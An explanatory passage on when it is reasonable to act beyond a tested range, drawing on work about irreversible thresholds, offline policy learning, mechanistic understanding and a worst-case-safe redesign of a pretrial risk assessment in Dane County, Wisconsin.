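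In Guillouet and Martimort's model, the quantity can never go down, so the planner should be careful from the start, while the threshold is probably still ahead. Caution matters less once the planner is nearly sure they have crossed it, because nothing can then lower the risk.

### When to go beyond the tested range anyway

A rule against ever leaving the tested range would be too strict, because it would prevent anyone from giving a new drug to a person for the first time and would keep many useful levers at whatever values people happened to try first. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that when AI agents learn from fixed records, excessive pessimism about unfamiliar situations makes them robust but less able to generalize. They instead consider many models that could explain the data, so that an agent can explore new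 situations in a controlled way.

Extrapolating is most justified when people understand the mechanism. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of measuring the gravitational constant in a laboratory and using it to calculate the energy needed to launch a rocket. Predicting a drug's effect on infants from a trial in adults is much less reliable, because nobody fully understands how it depends on age. Extrapolation is also more reasonable when mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. A researcher who steers a language model too hard gets some garbled text and can set the steering strength back to zero.

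When mistakes are more serious, people can still extrapolate if they plan for the worst plausible case. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to a risk assessment that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide how to release people before trial. The assessment follows fixed rules, so people with the same risk factors always get the same scores and recommendation. The data from 1,891 cases therefore can't directly show what would happen if the rules changed.

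Ben-Michael and colleagues chose the rule that did best in the worst case consistent with the data and with assumed limits on how outcomes could vary. They used the existing rule as a fallback. When they gave fairly little weight to avoiding a new violent crime, the assessment could safely classify more people as lower risk. When they gave it a lot of weight, their method kept the existing rule. It also kept the existing bail recommendations, because the data were too noisy to support a change. This approach makes harmful changes less likely if the assumed limits are right, but it will also reject some changes that would have helped.
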